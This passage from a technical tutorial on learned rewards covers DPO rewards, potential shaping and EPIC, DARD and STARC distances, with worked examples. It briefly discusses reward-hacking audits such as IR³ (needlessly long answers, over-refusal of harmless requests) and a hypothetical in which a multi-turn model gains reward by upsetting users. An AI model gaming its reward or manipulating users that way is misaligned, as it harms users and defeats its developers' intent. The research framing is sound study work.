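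Bou and colleagues measured remaining uncertainty by the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which was −897 when they processed the data in five rounds and −196 when they used a single round. They interpret this as a large reduction in ambiguity, but accuracy on pairs was 0.752 after five rounds and 0.760 after one. With exact calculations, splitting the same data into rounds would make no difference.

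Their approximation also treats the weights of different features as independent, which can hide ambiguity. Suppose two features always change by the same amount. The data then determine only the sum of their weights, so the difference between the weights should remain as uncertain as it was at the start. If the data contain 99 times as much information about the sum as the auditor initially had about each weight, the approximation gives a variance for the difference that is 100 times too small.

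The additional rounds did make the model's text more fluent. Training on the first-round reward had produced fragments such as "Edit. And". A wrong per-prompt constant could not have caused these fragments, because it does not affect training with a KL penalty. The first reward must have ranked answers to the same prompt badly, which more data can correct.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a reward function to distinguish one answer by the trained model from four answers by the earlier model. The per-prompt constant cancels in this task. They tested the method on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. A new model trained on the recovered reward won 46% to 49% of comparisons against the original trained model, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. Beigi and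 colleagues acknowledge that many rewards fit the same behavior, and they aim only to find one that explains the change.

They then divide the recovered reward into features and look for those that contribute unusually large amounts to the reward in known examples of reward hacking, such as needlessly long answers. This step compares answers to different prompts. A feature that depends only on the prompt adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to that prompt, so the training task cannot determine its weight, and the search might flag it by mistake. In their tests, the flagged features still distinguished hacked answers fairly well, scoring 0.86 to 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Retraining the model without these features is safer in this respect, because removing a feature that depends only on the prompt does not change the best policy. The most effective version reduced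 refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) objects that earlier audits inherit the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, and it focuses on pairs of answers that the inferred reward ranks incorrectly. This can correct rankings, but if both answers in every pair share a prompt, no weighting of the pairs can reveal the per-prompt constant or the rewards of individual tokens.

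### Safe and unsafe uses of the learned reward

The total reward is safe to use for choosing between answers to one prompt, since every equivalent reward ranks them the same way. It is also safe for training with a KL penalty, because equivalent rewards have the same best policy, but the constant by which they differ can still affect how smoothly training runs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues warn that without a suitable baseline, the estimated updates may vary so much that learning becomes unstable.

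This safety depends on the model having no influence over the prompts. In a conversation, the next prompt includes the model's previous answer. Suppose a reward model has learned only from comparisons within single turns, and its unknown constant happens to be 5 higher when the user is upset. A model trained to maximize the sum over several turns could then get more reward by upsetting the user.

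Absolute reward thresholds are unreliable even for judging single answers. A filter that rejects negative totals would accept both answers under the original reward but reject "Yes" under the DPO reward. If we subtracted 3 from each original total, the filter would reject both answers, although the raters' preferences would be the same in all three cases.

Rankings across prompts can also be wrong. Suppose a second prompt has two excellent answers, each with a true total of 10. Because the totals are equal, DPO leaves the reference model's probabilities unchanged, and both answers score 0. The answer "No" about the number 91 scores 0.380, although its true total is only 2. A developer who collected the highest-scoring answers from many prompts would therefore favor prompts where the reference model often does badly, because a good answer there exceeds the model's usual answers by more.

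Token scores are useful for estimating how a token changes the answer's prospects, but they do not show what raters valued. Even if raters cared only about how an answer ended, an early token that made a good ending more likely would score well.

### Data that would help

Finding each prompt's constant requires judgments that connect different prompts. Raters could score answers on a scale that means the same for every prompt, or compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. If they apply one standard throughout, repeatedly comparing a single pair of answers, one from each prompt, can determine the difference between the two prompts' constants, given enough comparisons. Connecting a thousand prompts takes at least 999 such pairs and still leaves one constant undetermined for the whole collection, which a reference answer with a known reward can set.

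Even perfect ratings of complete answers would not show how the reward is distributed over the tokens. Raters would have to judge individual steps. A rater comparing only the immediate rewards of the words "No" and "Yes" would prefer "No" with probability 0.269 in the original version and 0.881 in the version with the potential. As with other fragments, this works only if raters judge the step itself and not the later rewards it may lead to.

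## Planning with a learned reward: harmless and harmful uses

Suppose an observer of the small problem infers the shaped table, but the demonstrator's true rewards are in the original table. The observer builds a robot that acts on the learned reward. The shaping terms cancel if the robot adds up all rewards until the end of the episode, discounts them as the demonstrator did, and compares plans that begin in the same state. If any of these conditions fails, part of the potential can remain and change what the robot does.

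### Uses in the same environment

The shaped table is as good as the original in the environment where the demonstrations took place, provided the discount factor is the same. The robot takes "long" and then "finish", for a return of 1.8 under either table. In their paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. A reward learned from the demonstrations of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-seeking agent can differ from the true reward only in these ways, so it ranks every policy correctly.

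A reward learned from optimal demonstrations is only guaranteed to rank the best behavior first. For example, a reward of −100 for "short" fits the demonstrations as well as the true reward of 1. With that learned reward, a planner that stops early, after comparing only "short" with moving between A and B forever, will choose the loop, although the true returns are 1 for "short" and 0 for the loop. Skalse and Abate show that such errors are possible with optimal demonstrations in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions.

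The robot's owner may want it to avoid something the demonstrator didn't mind. Suppose the owner subtracts 1 from the reward for taking "long". Under the original table, the longer route then returns 0.8, so "short" becomes the better choice. Under the shaped table, the longer route returns 3.5 + 0.9 × (−3), which is also 0.8. The penalty has the same effect on the task whatever the potential is, because the shaping terms still cancel. Forbidding an action is harmless for the same reason, provided the remaining actions lead to the same states as before.

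Adding up rewards learned from several people is harmless too, since the sum of two shaping terms is a shaping term whose potential is the sum of the two potentials. Suppose a second person values "short" at 2, "finish" at 1 and the other steps at 0. Adding these values to the first person's original table gives totals of 3 for "short" and 2.7 for the longer route. Using the first person's shaped table instead gives the same totals.

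However, adding a penalty or summing two people's rewards requires the right scale. If the observer had assumed the wrong β and inferred rewards twice as large as the first person's true ones, the two people's totals would be 4 for "short" and 4.5 for "long", so the robot would switch to "long". The robot would also take "long" despite the owner's penalty of 1, because "long" would return 2.6 after the penalty and "short" only 2.

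### A different discount factor

A robot may need to be more patient than the person it learned from, or an engineer may lower the discount factor to make planning easier. Let γ be the demonstrator's discount factor and γ′ the robot's. The shaping term then splits into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ′)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is a shaping term for the new discount factor, so it cancels. The remainder acts as a real reward for arriving in s′.

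With γ′ = 0.4, the remainder gives the robot an extra reward of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for entering B. Under the original table, "short" returns 1 and "long" returns only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the robot should take "short". Under the shaped table, "long" returns 4.5 + 0.4 × (−3) = 3.3, so the robot takes "long".

A small change in the discount factor can be harmful, because the demonstrations don't limit how large the potential can be. With Φ(B) = −100, the learned rewards are −90 for "long" and 102 for "finish". At a discount factor of 0.89, the longer route is still better, with a true return of 1.78 compared with 1 for "short". But its return under the learned reward is only −90 + 0.89 × 102 = 0.78, so the robot takes "short".

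Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 54 that whenever the data cannot reveal shaping, some rewards that fit it equally well have different optimal policies after any change in the discount factor. The only exception is an environment where, in each state, all actions have the same effect, because the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They also prove in Theorem 55 that rewards that fit the data equally well can be as different as possible under the new discount factor, as measured by the STARC distance, which compares how two rewards rank policies.

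These theorems describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner might do better if the true reward is likely to be simple or sparse and the learner prefers such rewards. This preference would not help in the small problem. The original table has two nonzero rewards, but so does the table of advantages (−0.8 for "short" and −0.38 for "back"). A learner that preferred small numbers would choose the advantages, which would also lead the robot to take "long" at γ′ = 0.4.

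### Different dynamics

A robot may also learn in a simulator and work in a real building, where the same actions have different effects. Suppose that in the building "long" leads back to A instead of to B, and its true reward is still 0. The robot's best choice is then "short", which gives a return of 1.

The effect of the potential depends on how the observer stored the reward. If the learned reward is a function R(s,a,s′), the shaping formula gives 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(A) = 0 for a step from A back to A, so the robot correctly takes "short". If the observer stored the reward as r(s,a), the entry for "long" is 4.5 wherever the action leads. The robot collects 4.5 at every step, for a return of 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45, and never takes the available reward of 1.

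Shaping in the form R(s,a,s′) is harmless under any dynamics because it cancels along each trajectory, whatever caused the trajectory to take its course. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards agree about all gambles over trajectories from the same start exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and a positive factor. In r(s,a), the expected potential of the next state under the old dynamics is fixed in the table. Under new dynamics, the table therefore pays the robot an extra

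γE_old[Φ(S′)] − γE_new[Φ(S′)]

each time it takes the action, which is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 in the example.

A less drastic change can do just as much harm. Suppose "long" still leads to B 80% of the time, but the robot slips to End the other 20%, with a true reward of 0 either way. The best policy is still "long" and then "finish", for an expected return of 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. Under the shaped r(s,a), however, the expected return from B is −3 for "finish" and about −2.7 for repeatedly going "back" and taking "long". The robot therefore keeps looping until it slips, and its true return is 0. If Φ(B) were 50 instead of 5, a 1% chance of slipping would be enough to cause this.

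Using R(s,a,s′) avoids this mistake but allows successor redistribution. Suppose the demonstrations come from the environment where "long" slips 20% of the time. A learner could infer a reward of −20 for reaching B and 80 for slipping, because the average is 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 80 = 0. If the robot then works in a building where "long" slips 10% of the time, the average reward for "long" becomes 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 80 = −10, and the robot avoids the longer route even though that route is now safer.

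Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that successor redistribution can change any true reward to have any chosen expected rewards in the new environment, for all states and actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments. The proof uses two linear equations for each such state and action, one that preserves the expected reward in the old environment and one that sets it in the new environment. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions cannot be multiples of each other.

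Skalse and Abate show that a change in a single state is enough to break any guarantee that the optimal policies will be right. In their example, an agent that tries to move right on a slippery grid goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes has the same average as a reward of −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal move. If the slipping stops, only the straight move remains, and the optimal directions under the two rewards are opposite.

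An observer could rule out redistribution by assuming that the true reward has the form r(s,a), but a shaping term would then become harmful under new dynamics. Collecting different data can help more than changing how the reward is stored. Unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories reveal redistribution, so an R(s,a,s′) learned from them carries over to new dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same and the robot takes no step that was unreachable in training.

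Unreachable steps cause errors unrelated to the potential. When "long" led to B, it never led back to A, so no demonstration could give evidence about the reward for that step. The shaped R(s,a,s′) worked in the new building only because we filled in the missing entry with the shaping formula. A learner could have put any number there. Skalse and colleagues note that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the result depends mostly on the learner's built-in preferences among rewards.

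### Planning only a few steps ahead

Planning to the end of a long task can take too much computation, so a robot may look only n steps ahead, act, and plan again. Shaping then adds γⁿΦ(sₙ) to the return of each plan that ends in sₙ, which can differ between plans. With one step of lookahead, the original table gives a return of 0 for "long" and 1 for "short", so the robot takes "short". The shaped table gives 4.5 for "long" and 1 for "short", so the robot takes "long".

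Here the shaped table happens to lead to the better choice, because its potential makes up for the planner's short horizon. But someone who infers a reward from behavior does not choose the potential. With Φ(B) = −5, "long" would have looked even worse than in the original table.

Two steps of lookahead are enough in the small problem, because every two-step plan from A ends in A or End, where the potential is zero. In larger problems, the leftover shrinks as the planner looks further ahead, but slowly if the discount factor is close to 1. At γ = 0.9, it falls to a tenth of the final state's potential after 22 steps, and at γ = 0.99 after 230.

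The robot can remove the leftover entirely by adding the discounted value of the final state to each plan's total. The value of B is 2 under the original table and −3 under the shaped one, so "long" is worth 1.8 under both (0 + 1.8 and 4.5 − 2.7). The final state's value must come from the same reward as the steps, because combining the shaped reward for "long" with the original value of B would give 6.3.

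### Clipping, minima and percentages

Engineers sometimes clip rewards, replacing any number outside a fixed range with the nearest limit, so that extreme values don't disrupt learning. Clipping to the range from −2 to 2 leaves the original table unchanged. In the shaped table, it lowers "long" from 4.5 to 2 and raises "finish" and "back" to −2. Moving from A to B and back now earns 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 per round trip, and repeating this forever returns 0.2 / 0.19, or about 1.05. The robot therefore moves back and forth forever instead of finishing, because "short" returns only 1 and "long" followed by "finish" returns only 0.2.

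A cautious engineer might learn several rewards and use the lowest one for each step. Taking the minimum of the original and shaped tables gives 1 for "short", 0 for "long", −3 for "finish" and −5 for "back". The longer route now returns −2.7, so the robot takes "short", even though the longer route is better under both tables. This happens because the minimum uses the original table's low reward for the first step and the shaped table's low reward for the second.

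Changing only some of the rewards by a percentage also breaks the cancellation. In the original table, raising the reward for "finish" by 50% takes it from 2 to 3, and the return of the longer route rises to 2.7. In the shaped table, the same percentage change turns −3 into −4.5, so a change that seems to encourage finishing discourages it. The return falls to 0.45, and the robot switches to "short". Adding a fixed bonus of 1 to "finish" would instead raise the return by 0.9 under both tables.

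### Return levels and start states

Some decisions depend on the return itself rather than on how it compares with the alternatives. Suppose the owner lets the robot work only if its expected return from A is at least 1.5, and otherwise asks a person to do the task. The original and shaped tables both give 1.8, but only because they have the same potential in A. The advantages fit the demonstrations equally well but give an expected return of 0, so the robot would never work. The owner could safely use a rule based on differences, such as asking for help unless the best route beats "short" by at least 0.5.

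Choosing where the robot starts is unsafe because shaping lowers the value of each state by a different amount. Suppose the owner can place the robot in A or B. B is the better start under the original table, where it is worth 2 and A is worth 1.8. Shaping lowers B's value to −3, which makes A look better.

The following table shows how potential shaping, successor redistribution and an unknown positive scale affect each use. It assumes that no step is new to the learner and, except where noted, that the dynamics stay the same.

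| Use of the reward | Potential shaping | Successor redistribution | Unknown scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in the same environment | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Adding a known penalty | harmless | harmless | harmful |
| Summing learned rewards | harmless | harmless | harmful |
| New dynamics, with R(s,a,s′) | harmless | harmful | harmless |
| New dynamics, with r(s,a) | harmful | does not arise | harmless |
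| New discount factor | harmful | harmless | harmless |
| Short lookahead without a final value | harmful | harmless | harmless |
| Clipping or minima for each step | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Threshold for the expected return | harmful | harmless | harmful |
| Choosing between start states | harmful | harmless | harmless |

### Predicting how people respond to a change

Economists face the same problem when they use past choices to predict the effect of a new policy. They call such a prediction a counterfactual, and say it is identified if every reward that fits the observed choices leads to the same prediction. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out when counterfactuals are identified for almost any change to the problem. In their models, which have no terminal states, the data leave one number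 per state unknown, as they do with the potential.

When a change rescales an action's rewards or adds known amounts to them, the condition from Kalouptsidi and colleagues means that the prediction is identified if the change turns every shaping term for the old problem into a shaping term for the new one. A known subsidy meets this condition because it leaves the shaping term unchanged. Multiplying all rewards by the same number also meets it, because this only multiplies the potential. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that, apart from adding one constant to every reward, these are the only changes to rewards that are safe under all dynamics. Adding a constant is safe only because the problems they study never end.

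Removing an option is safe if the remaining options have the same effects as before. Adding one is much harder, because its rewards and transitions must both be suitable combinations of those of existing options. Predictions about new dynamics or a new discount factor are identified only in special cases. If a researcher replaces one group's rewards with another group's for only some actions, the result is not identified, because the new reward table mixes two unrelated potentials. If the researcher replaces the rewards for all actions, the prediction is identified when both groups face the same dynamics.

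A firm's decision to enter or leave a market shows how percentages can mislead. The firm pays an entry cost, pays a fixed cost in every period it stays, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Researchers cannot determine all three numbers from the firm's choices, so they usually set one to zero. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the true entry cost is 9, the fixed cost is 1 and the scrap value is 4. A researcher who assumes a fixed cost of zero must infer an entry cost of 18 and a scrap value of 14 to explain the same choices. The two sets of numbers differ by a shaping term with a potential of −10 for being in the market.

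Suppose the government pays half the entry cost. In reality, a firm that enters and leaves one period later pays 4.5 and gets back 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so it loses 0.9. In the researcher's model, it pays 9 and gets back 12.6, so repeatedly entering and leaving is profitable. In a simulation of this problem, Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that assuming zero fixed costs exaggerated the effects of a percentage subsidy on turnover and welfare, and that assuming zero scrap value led to wrong predictions, which could even have the wrong sign. A subsidy of a fixed amount would have avoided the problem.

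The same distinction matters in the economist John Rust's model of when a bus company replaces an engine. If replacement costs can vary with mileage, past choices are enough to predict the effect of a fixed tax on each replacement, but not the effect of a 10% rise in replacement costs.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also studied the problem in data on American farmland, whose owners decide whether to plant crops. An earlier study had assumed that some of the costs of switching between land uses were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues rejected that assumption, using resale prices as evidence of what land is worth to its owners. The models with and without the assumption predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted changes in opposite directions when the cost of replanting rose, which resembles a fertilizer tax. The wrong assumption therefore distorted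 only the second prediction, even though both predictions used the same data and the same model of choice.

Assumptions about the reward can make some predictions about new dynamics safe. In many models of firms, the unknown part of the reward depends only on the firm's own situation, such as whether it is already in the market, while the effect of demand on profits has a known form. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the data can then determine how strongly demand affects profits, if demand varies enough. Because the remaining potential does not depend on demand, researchers can predict how firms would respond to more volatile demand, but only if the assumed form is correct.

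Predicting how people will respond to a policy is not always enough to tell how much they will gain from it. Shaping does not affect the gain from a known subsidy, because it shifts each state's value by the same amount before and after the subsidy. But if a policy doubles all rewards, an optimal agent in A would gain 1.8 under the original table and 10 under the equally well-fitting table in which A is worth 10, even though it would behave the same way in both cases.

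Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review similar methods for predicting how people travel. They warn that a reward that reproduces current routes may not give credible predictions about a toll or a road closure. The results for known penalties and removed options assume that everything else stays the same, but when a toll diverts drivers to other roads, congestion changes the travel times there, so the researcher also needs a model of how drivers affect one another. A flexible reward can also absorb errors in the recorded routes or hide the fact that some routes were unavailable. Tran and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well these methods predict the effects of actual interventions or transfer between road networks.

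## Reading and comparing learned rewards

A person who reads a shaped reward to learn about the demonstrator can be badly misled, even though a robot can act well on the same reward. Someone who believed the shaped table, which gives 4.5 for "long" and −3 for "finish", might try to help the demonstrator by taking them to B and leaving them there. This would be worth nothing to the demonstrator if the original table is the true one.

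Changing the potential can change whether a state looks like a means or a goal, while the demonstrator's choices stay the same. With Φ(B) = 0, all of the longer route's reward comes from finishing, and B is only a means. With Φ(B) = 2, arriving in B earns 1.8 and finishing earns nothing, so B looks like the goal. With a higher potential, finishing earns a negative reward, so it looks like a penalty the demonstrator accepts for having been in B.

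The advantages are also the same, so a reader can rely on them if the observer had the right β, but not on any single entry in the table.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Learning a reward from comparisons can unintentionally add a potential to it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where people judge fragments by regret but the learning algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The values that best fit such preferences are the optimal advantages, which the researcher then uses as rewards.

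In the small problem, the learned table would be −0.8 for "short", −0.38 for "back" and 0 for the other two steps. An agent can act optimally on this table without planning. Knox and colleagues prove that such a table has the same optimal policies as the true reward, whatever discount factor the planner uses. They also note that Ng and colleagues had recommended the corresponding potential, the optimal value, for fast learning.

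Learned advantages are not exact, however, and comparisons between fragments of equal length cannot determine a constant added to all of them. Suppose the algorithm adds 0.3 to every advantage, which gives −0.5 for "short", 0.3 for "long", 0.3 for "finish" and −0.08 for "back". An agent that takes the highest number in each state still goes "long" and then "finish". An agent that treats the numbers as rewards and plans ahead gets 0.3 − 0.072 = 0.228 for each round trip between A and B. Repeating the trip forever returns 1.2, while finishing returns 0.57, so this agent never finishes.

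Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned numbers in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They generated the preferences from the regret model, with or without noise, and varied the number of preferences from 10 to 1,000. The two agents did equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the highest total learned reward around any loop predicted which agent did better. If that total was positive, the planning agent never stopped, which was a mistake when the best policy was to finish. If it was negative, the planning agent always stopped, which was a mistake when the best policy was to continue. In the last two runs, both agents were close to optimal.

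Adding zero-reward steps after the end of the task reduces this problem. On 30 larger grids, it moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. Without these steps, agents that planned with the learned advantages did poorly. On the 90 small grids, subtracting the highest learned advantage in each state by hand removed every difference between the two agents. The researchers advise against this because it could change the best policy if people had actually judged by partial return.

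The mistake has a benefit, because on 100 grids a standard learning algorithm found good policies faster with the learned advantages than with the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why the partial-return model works so well in practice although it describes people poorly. But a computer generated all their preferences by following the regret model exactly. People in the delivery game did not follow it exactly, so numbers learned from real people may be neither rewards nor advantages.

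The learned score for a chat model can also be read as an advantage. Developers usually train the model to maximize the score of each answer without considering later turns. That would need a justification if the score were a reward, but an advantage already takes later turns into account. On this interpretation, the score measures how far an answer falls short of the best one, not how much the user gained from it.

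### One representative for each class

A reader can avoid being misled by an arbitrary potential by replacing each reward with its canonical form, one representative chosen by rule from all the rewards that differ only by changes treated as irrelevant. An obvious rule is to shape each reward with its own optimal value:

R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) − V(s).

The original and shaped tables then give the same result:

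| Step | From the original table | From the shaped table | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "short" | 1 + 0 − 1.8 | 1 + 0 − 1.8 | −0.8 |
| A, "long" | 0 + 1.8 − 1.8 | 4.5 − 2.7 − 1.8 | 0 |
| B, "finish" | 2 + 0 − 2 | −3 + 0 + 3 | 0 |
| B, "back" | 0 + 1.62 − 2 | −5 + 1.62 + 3 | −0.38 |

The potential cancels, and the result is again the table of optimal advantages.

This rule has two drawbacks for comparing rewards. Finding the optimal value means solving the task, which researchers compare rewards partly to avoid. The optimal policy also changes with the reward, so negating a reward does not always negate its canonical form. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the original table, the best policy is to move between A and B forever for a return of 0. The canonical form is then −1 for "short", −2 for "finish" and 0 for the other two steps, which is not the negative of the previous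 form.

A fixed policy solves both problems, even if the policy is not a good one. If the agent picks actions uniformly at random, A is worth 1.19 and B is worth 1.54 under the original table. The formula then gives −0.19 for "short", 0.19 for "long", 0.46 for "finish" and −0.46 for "back". The shaped table, where A is worth 1.19 and B is worth −3.46, gives the same four numbers. They are the advantages of the random policy, so, like the optimal advantages, they are not a list of what the person values.

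### EPIC: comparison without a policy

The usual way to test a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue that bad behavior may come from the training rather than the reward, and that an agent can behave well even when the reward is wrong. For example, if a user ranks three destinations and the learned reward swaps the last two, the agent still goes to the user's favorite. The error affects its choice only when the favorite is unavailable.

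They proposed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares the rewards directly. Its canonical form is

R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,U,T) − R(s,U,T) − γR(S,U,T)],

where S and T are states and U is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. In effect, EPIC shapes each reward with the average immediate reward for leaving each state. Shaping lowers that average by Φ(s), apart from a constant shared by all states, and so the potential cancels. The distance between two rewards is then

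√((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the correlation between their canonical forms over a chosen collection of steps, the coverage distribution. The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping and a positive scale, and 1 if their canonical forms are perfectly opposed.

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses EPIC to check rewards from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. These rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches, so EPIC's correction is the same for every step and the distance depends only on the correlation between the raw rewards.

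EPIC can detect reward differences that behavior in one environment does not reveal. On a small grid, Gleave and colleagues compared a reward for following a path with one that puts a cliff beside it. Both have the same optimal policy if the agent's moves always succeed, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent may slip, the optimal policy for the cliff reward takes a detour.

They also prove that the return an agent loses by optimizing the wrong reward is at most

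16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. The number K is larger when the coverage distribution gives little weight to steps that the two optimal policies take. This guarantees that the loss disappears as the distance approaches zero, but the bound can be very loose. In the small problem, a uniform distribution over all 18 combinations of state, action and next state allows K = 18. A distance of 0.01 then permits a loss of about 29 times the size of the reward, although even the worst policy from A loses only 1.8.

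Experiments give more practical support. The researchers learned several rewards for a maze from simulated data, then trained new agents on them in that maze and in another with the wall in a different place:

| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Return in the same maze | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | about 0 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
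| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The last two rows come from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy and a reward together. The policies trained with these rewards scored about −5 in the first maze, so imitating the expert well did not indicate that the reward would work for a new agent.

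The distance also depends on which steps are used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward that was correct except near a "mirage", where it was higher than at the goal. An agent trained on it scored −30.4. On steps from random exploration, which rarely reached the mirage, the distance was only 0.017. On a mixture of random and expert behavior, it rose to 0.397.

### DARD: allowing for impossible steps

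EPIC draws states independently, so it evaluates steps that cannot happen, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. It includes these steps because they might be possible in another environment, but a reward is learned without data about them. In the small problem, two actions and three next states give six conceivable steps out of A, and only two can occur. Suppose the learned reward gives 60 for the impossible step in which "short" leads back to A. With uniform distributions, the average reward for leaving A rises by 10. Relative to "finish", the canonical rewards for "short" and "long" fall by 10 and the one for "back" rises by 9, although the task is the same.

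Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore use a model of the dynamics. Their method, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), has the canonical form

R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,U,W) − R(s,U,T) − γR(T,U,W)],

where T is a state that action U could lead to from s, and W is a state it could lead to from s′. The distance again comes from the correlation.

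"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" tests DARD on a shaped version of the true reward, with the values for impossible steps replaced by noise. In a simulation where an agent avoids bouncing balls, the distance between this reward and the true one was 0 under DARD and 0.642 under EPIC. An agent trained on this noisy reward scored 12.2, about as well as one trained on the shaped reward without noise.

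In a robot-arm task, the EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.165 for a reward learned from comparisons and 0.182 for one learned by regression. This order was wrong, because the resulting policies scored 32.8 and 82.3. The DARD distances, 0.064 and 0.050, were in the right order, but the gap was too small to suggest such a large difference in performance. When Wulfe and colleagues used steps from an expert instead of a random agent, the DARD distances for the same types of reward rose to 0.251 and 0.184. DARD distances are therefore useful for ranking rewards on the same data, but not as an absolute measure of quality. The researchers also warn that noise can dominate when neighboring steps have nearly equal rewards, as they often do in robotics.

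DARD can still include impossible steps, because its last term uses rewards for moving from a state reachable from s to one reachable from s′. For the step from A to B, this can include the reward for the impossible step from End to A. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses data in which many possible steps are missing. Its canonical form adds seven averaged rewards to the original one, arranged so that the potentials left over from the averages cancel one another.

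### STARC: tying distance to regret

EPIC and DARD remove potential shaping but not successor redistribution, which also leaves behavior unchanged. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that remove both. A STARC distance first converts each of the two reward functions to a linear canonical form, such as the one based on the value of a fixed policy, averaged over the possible next states. It then divides each result by its size, so that scale does not matter, and measures the distance between them.

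The table below shows why the preparation is necessary. It compares the original reward in the small problem with three others, using the random policy and straight-line distance. The last reward gives 2 for "short" and 1 for "finish", like the second person's reward in the previous section.

| Reward compared with the original | Distance between raw rewards | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped table | 8.38 | 0 |
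| "Finish" worth 3 instead of 2 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Second person's reward | 1.41 | 1.85 |

The raw distance is largest for the one reward that leads to identical behavior, whereas the STARC distance, which can be at most 2 here, is largest for the reward of the person who would do the opposite in both states.

The guarantee concerns an agent that switches from one policy to another because the learned reward rates the new one at least as highly. Under the true reward, the loss from this switch is at most

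U × (best return − worst return) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any two rewards, some such switch loses at least a fixed share of the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

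EPIC's bound is weaker because it depends on the size of the rewards instead of the range of returns, and potential shaping can make the rewards arbitrarily large without changing that range. EPIC also lacks a lower bound. Gleave and colleagues argued that no distance could have a lower bound in every environment, since all policies are equally good where the agent's actions have no effect. STARC obtains its lower bound by fixing the environment.

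A STARC distance can be misleading if it is calculated with the wrong dynamics. Under the original dynamics, the reward of −20 for reaching B and 80 for slipping has a distance of 0 from the true reward, yet it misled the robot once slips became rarer. Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the agent will use the reward.

The experiments in "STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" tested 223 ways of comparing rewards on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and the loss from optimizing the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Measuring size and distance by absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The choice of measure mattered far more for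 EPIC's canonical form, whose correlation fell to 0.052 with one combination. The researchers call the evidence indicative but not conclusive.

Estimating the distance is harder in large environments. In a simulated robot arm, the STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped version should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were in the right order, with 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated distances to noise, which always counts as a difference. But the distance to the negated reward should have been 2, so the noise seems to have moved both extremes towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards.

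### Choosing the most readable version

All these distances need a second reward for comparison, and in practice the true one is usually unknown. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, suggest using the freedom in the potential to make a single reward easier to read. They search for the potential that minimizes a quantity such as the average absolute reward, which favors tables with many zeros, or the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favors smooth curves. A logarithmic version of each reduces the influence of large numbers.

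Jenner and Gleave tested their method on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. They hid this pattern by adding shaping from various potentials, including a random one, and the method recovered something close to the original each time. With rewards learned from simulated comparisons, it made the goal somewhat more visible, but the result stayed noisy. With rewards learned from demonstrations by the adversarial method, no potential could bring the result close to the true reward, which shows that the learned reward differed from the true one by more than shaping. In mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, they similarly interpret the remaining noise as real errors in the learned reward.

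The method makes a reward easier to inspect, but the simplest version need not be the one the person has in mind. In the small problem, the potential that minimizes the sum of the absolute rewards leads to a table that nobody started with:

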